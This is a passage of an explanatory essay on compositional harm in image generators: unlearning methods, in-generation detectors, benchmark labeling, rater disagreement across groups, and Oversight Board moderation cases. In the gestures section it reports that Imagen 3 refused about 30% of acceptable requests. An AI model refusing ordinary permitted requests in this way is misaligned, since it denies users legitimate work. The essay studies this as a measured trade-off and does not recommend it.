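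TRuST's scores for combinations may overstate its success, because the method uses CLIP scores to choose which weights to change and the researchers then use CLIP scores to measure the result. People might still see a child drinking in an image with a low score. The tests against deliberate evasion used a single explicit concept, so they don't show whether an erased combination stays erased. The scores also cover only four combinations, while TwoHamsters alone has 51.

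Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, try to remove a harmful relation between two objects while keeping harmless ones, such as a child standing beside a bottle of wine. In the training data, they mark one relation for removal, such as "child, drinking, wine", and others to keep, including a harmless one between the same two objects. They tested the method on CLIP, using a child eating a hamburger as a harmless stand-in for the relation to be removed. The similarity between pictures of this and reworded descriptions fell from 0.30 to −0.39, while similarities for the safe examples changed by at most 0.06. CLIP doesn't generate images, so it is still unknown whether the method would work in a generator.

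### Stopping a picture while it forms

A service can also leave the generator's abilities intact and stop individual pictures before they are finished. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector that inspects the unfinished picture during denoising. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, combines such a detector with two earlier steps. First, a classifier that uses the generator's own text encoder sorts prompts into unsafe, risky and benign. The system then blocks the unsafe prompts and alters the encoded words of the risky ones to steer the model towards a safe picture. Partway through denoising, the detector estimates the finished picture and stops generation if it finds a problem.

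On five current models, the system had a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% in its developers' own test. It interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than separate checks before and after generation did. When it stopped a picture midway, it saved at least half of the denoising steps.

The test covered sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters, all of which a detector can recognise without considering how elements combine. Altering risky words would help little with a prompt for a child and a wine bottle, since neither term is risky on its own. The midway detector is more promising because it examines the whole scene at a point when the layout has usually formed. It would still need training on harmful combinations, and even then might miss many unfamiliar ones, as the retrained image filters did.

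Commercial services already depend heavily on refusal. Lee and colleagues found that most of GPT-5's harmless results came from refusals, where either the surrounding service blocked the request or the model declined in words. Refusing a request that combines "child" and "wine" leaves the model able to depict each of them in later requests, which erasure struggles to do. However, the service must first recognise the combination.

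## Who decides that a combination is harmful

The failure rates in the TwoHamsters study depend on its own authors' judgement that each of its 51 pairs is harmful. When researchers ask a wider range of people about generated pictures, gestures or memes, the answers often differ. Social media companies face the same problem, and have both missed implied insults and wrongly removed posts in which minority groups described themselves.

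### Meteors beside racist stereotypes

Some TwoHamsters pairs repeat old racist stereotypes about Black people, Muslims or Chinese people. TwoHamsters also classifies a meteor with Earth, rubbish with a city, a sandstorm with a city, and a child with a clown as societal harm and public crisis. It classifies a student with a worn-out backpack as harassment or defamation.

Including the milder pairs is defensible. Zhang and colleagues required only that a combination could plausibly suggest something harmful, and they recorded the possible harm and the target group for each pair. The prompts also had to convey that harm, so a prompt for the backpack pair might describe classmates mocking a poor pupil. A realistic picture of a disaster could cause panic if someone shared it as news. A test limited to notorious stereotypes would leave out the ambiguous cases that are probably hardest for filters.

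The argument against calling a picture of a meteor heading for Earth harmful is that it is an ordinary image for a science lesson or a film poster. It targets nobody, and it misleads people only if someone presents it as real. In that case most of the harm comes from the caption, which a user can add after the picture leaves the service.

These pairs could inflate the failure rates, but probably not by much. GPT-image-2 produced the harmful combination for 84% of 510 text prompts, ten for each pair. The eight pairs in the societal harm category account for 80 of those prompts. Even if all 80 had produced the combination, the rate for the other 430 would still be 81%. If the 80 prompts instead stay in the test and their pictures count as harmless, the rate could fall to 68%.

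The mixture of cases has more effect on what the score means. The models' average defence rate was close to zero both for a racist stereotype about Black people and food and for Elon Musk with a trash can. The score weights these failures equally, although few people would consider them equally serious. A developer could also improve the score by making a model refuse to draw disasters, without reducing the number of racist pictures it produces.

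### What an agreement of 0.73 means

The three experts who checked the pictures settled disagreements by majority vote, and Zhang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.73 on a measure called Gwet's AC1. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

$$AC_1=\frac{p_a-p_e}{1-p_e}\qquad p_e=2q(1-q)$$

Here $p_a$ is how often two raters agree, $q$ is the share of all answers that are "yes", and $p_e$ is an estimate of how often raters would agree by chance.

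The scale is the same as for Cohen's kappa, the measure used for the Hateful Memes dataset, but kappa estimates chance agreement differently. If all raters say "yes" equally often, its estimate is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is high when most answers are the same. The two measures can therefore give very different scores for identical answers:

| Share of "yes" answers | How often two raters agree | AC1 | Kappa |
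|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of "yes" answers, but about 17,500 of the roughly 20,000 prompts that reached the experts were kept, so "yes" was probably the usual answer. AC1 is a defensible choice for such data, because kappa can be very low even when raters agree on most items. But the AC1 of 0.73 can't be compared with the kappa of 0.68 for Hateful Memes, so it doesn't show that the TwoHamsters labels are more reliable.

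A bigger limitation is that the experts compared each picture with its intended safety status, so they already knew the expected answer. Their agreement shows that a few colleagues applied their own list fairly consistently, but it is little evidence of whether people outside the team would have listed the same pairs.

### One picture in four places

Suppose a picture shows a child drinking from a glass of wine. Its meaning depends on who uses it and for what:

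| Use | Purpose | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| News report on underage drinking | To illustrate a problem | Probably nobody, unless the child is recognisable |
| History lesson about a time when children drank weak wine | To show a past custom | Probably nobody |
| Cartoon about drinks advertising | To criticise a company | The company's reputation |
| Message to a recovering alcoholic, with her son's face on the child | To harass her | The woman and her son |

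The verdict can also depend on details such as whether the child is drinking the wine or carrying it to an adult. Many Christians would find the scene ordinary if the child were taking communion. A family that gives a teenager a little wine at home may seem normal in one country and irresponsible in another.

A filter can check the picture for the relation between the child and the glass, and an uploaded photograph of the son would be a clue about the target. There are usually no such clues about the audience or the place.

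### Disagreement between groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how differently people judge generated pictures. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 pictures, shown with their prompts, for how harmful they found the picture themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. The resulting dataset is called DIVE.

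Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. This overstates how much people usually disagree, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that had divided earlier raters.

The differences between groups were real but small. The probability that a woman rated personal harm higher than a man did was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White raters, at 0.57, and the difference between the youngest and oldest age groups was negligible, at 0.503. When people estimated the harm to others, the gender figure fell to 0.52 and the Black-White figure to 0.53. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between individuals, and a panel with one member from each group would not capture it.

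Small average differences between groups can change the verdict on particular pictures. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for pictures that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Among 450 pictures that concerned bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that other people passed, and a service that used a general panel would miss these.

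Trained raters and automatic filters also missed many of the bias pictures that the diverse raters considered harmful. Part of this gap exists because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each person's two harm ratings.

Asking a language model to imagine different viewpoints is a poor substitute for asking people. When a small version of Google's Gemma model was asked to rate the pictures as a member of each group, its ratings correlated with that group's at 0.23 on average. Without a description of the group, the correlation was 0.02. Zhang and colleagues used a similar technique to find candidate pairs, but proposing a possible insult is easier than predicting how a group will rate it. A larger model might do better at both.

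### Gestures and memes across borders

In the United States, crossed fingers mean good luck, but in Vietnam the gesture can be offensive, especially to women. The gesture and the country are each harmless alone, so this is a kind of compositional harm. However, the country may be where the viewer lives rather than something shown in the picture.

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements on 288 combinations of a gesture and a country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people from the relevant part of the world judged each one. The researchers classed a combination as offensive if at least three people found it rude or worse, or if even one called it hateful. All five called the "OK" sign hateful in Turkey, where it can be a homophobic insult.

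People from the same region often disagreed as well. At least one rater found the gesture offensive in 221 of the combinations, and at least one found it acceptable in 165. These counts add up to 98 more than the total number of combinations, so raters must have disagreed on at least 98 of them, about a third. The researchers matched raters to regions, not individual countries, so some raters may have been judging a neighbouring country's customs.

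Yerukola and colleagues then asked two image generators for the gestures by name. Google's Imagen 3 refused 47.7% of the offensive requests but also about 30% of the acceptable ones. DALL-E 3 refused few acceptable requests, but it also refused only 10.7% of the offensive ones. When the request instead described a harmless purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, DALL-E 3 drew a gesture that was offensive in the country named in 84.1% of cases, and Imagen 3 did so in 60.5%.

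Both generators are now old, and their successors may be better at recognizing gestures. But GPT Image 2's weaker results in Chinese suggest that protection is still uneven.

Memes show a similar pattern. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, had people from several countries label the same 300 memes, translated into five languages. On average, the labels from two countries matched for 74% of the memes. The United States and India agreed least, at 67%. The vision-language models in the study agreed most with the American labels, even when the meme and the instructions were in another country's main language.

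### What Meta's reviewers missed

The Oversight Board is an independent body whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its decision in *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerned an edited version of a Disney cartoon about the Pied Piper. In the edited version, rats took over the Croatian city of Knin until a piper led them into a tractor and they disappeared forever.

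The video never mentioned Serbs, but people who knew the local history understood that the rats represented them. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, in an operation that drove out many ethnic Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors. The piper came from a village associated with a song celebrating that operation. Viewers who didn't know this would probably have seen a children's story.

Users reported the video 397 times, and about 40 Croatian-speaking reviewers decided that it broke no rules. The reviewers knew the language and presumably the region, but Meta had told them to apply the letter of its policy without assessing intent. They seem to have concluded that a comparison with animals broke the rules only if it named its target. By the time the case reached the Oversight Board, people had viewed the video more than 380,000 times.

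The Board ruled that the video was hate speech and contained a veiled threat. It told Meta to make clear that an implied reference to a protected group counts if people would reasonably understand it. The Board considered the history of the conflict, the apparent intent, the format and the size of the audience. It also cited users' comments, which showed that viewers had understood the reference. An image generator would have had the town's name and the rats, but not the comments or an audience.

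The Oversight Board's January 2024 decision, *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, involved a much less popular post. It showed curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with a Polish pun that encouraged suicide. Three reviewers passed it. Meta explained that its guidelines treated an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept, not on people. It later accepted that the pun made sense only if the curtains represented people. The Board pointed out that the user's profile contained the words "I am a transphobe", which would have made the intent clear.

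### Blocking by the likely reading

A service could block a picture whenever a reasonable viewer would probably find it harmful. This standard is close to the Board's rule for implied references, and it would cover a racist stereotype even if the user claimed to mean nothing by it. The service also wouldn't have to guess anyone's motives.

It is hard to choose which viewers' judgment a service should follow. If it follows the majority, it will miss insults that mainly the target group recognises, but if it blocks whatever any group would flag, it will block much more. In the DIVE simulation, adding the pictures flagged by South Asian, Latino or Black raters would block 28 to 80 more of the 450 bias pictures, depending on how much the three sets overlap.

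This policy can also suppress pictures that minority groups make of themselves. The TwoHamsters list includes an Asian person with a mathematical formula and a Muslim with an aeroplane. A filter that learned these pairs too broadly could block a poster for an Asian mathematician's lecture or a picture of a Muslim family going on holiday.

Meta has made comparable mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* concerns a picture that Meta removed from a set of nine about older lesbian couples in Brazil. The removed picture contained no slur, though two others in the set contained one that the user, herself a lesbian, was reclaiming. Meta responded to that decision in its own *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026). Meta had earlier removed an Indigenous artist's post as hate speech, but the Board found that the post was meant to raise awareness of crimes against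 Indigenous people. The Board chooses its cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

### Requiring evidence of intent or a target

A service could instead allow ambiguous pictures unless there is a sign of hostility, such as a real person's face, an insulting instruction or a history of abuse. This would protect the history teacher and the cartoonist. It works best for harassment, where the user often has to identify the victim to get the picture they want.

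Judging by intent works poorly on people who know how to appear innocent. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone spreading hateful pictures would want to be able to deny their meaning, and ordinary objects make denial easy. A service that searched a user's past requests for signs of hostility would find more evidence of intent, but it would intrude on the user's privacy. Some harms also don't depend on intent. A tourist office that unknowingly puts an obscene gesture on a poster will still offend people.

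Meta doesn't ask its ordinary reviewers to guess at intent, because it believes this would invite "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". This is a serious concern, because reviewers may be quicker to see hostility in some users than in others. But in the Knin case, ignoring intent led to 40 consistent decisions that were all wrong by the Board's standard.

### Leaving it to the point of sharing

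The most permissive policy is to generate the picture and let social networks deal with any misuse. Moderators there can consider the caption, the account and the replies, which a generator doesn't have. This policy suits the pictures of the meteor and the sandstorm, which do little harm until someone presents them as news. It also leaves people free to make pictures for private use.

The harm falls on whoever sees the picture before a moderator acts. Users reported the Polish post 12 times, but Meta's automated systems closed ten of those reports without human review. Someone can also send a picture in a private message or post it on a site with little moderation, so the generator may have been the only service that could have stopped it.

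Moderators don't always have more context than the service that generated an image. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerned a poem posted on Instagram in 2025 as a series of eight images. The poem used two slurs while criticising people who would not protest on behalf of the groups those slurs target. Meta's system sent only the image with both slurs to a reviewer, who removed it. The Board considered it virtually impossible to judge that image correctly without the other seven. A service that had generated all eight in one conversation would have had the whole poem.
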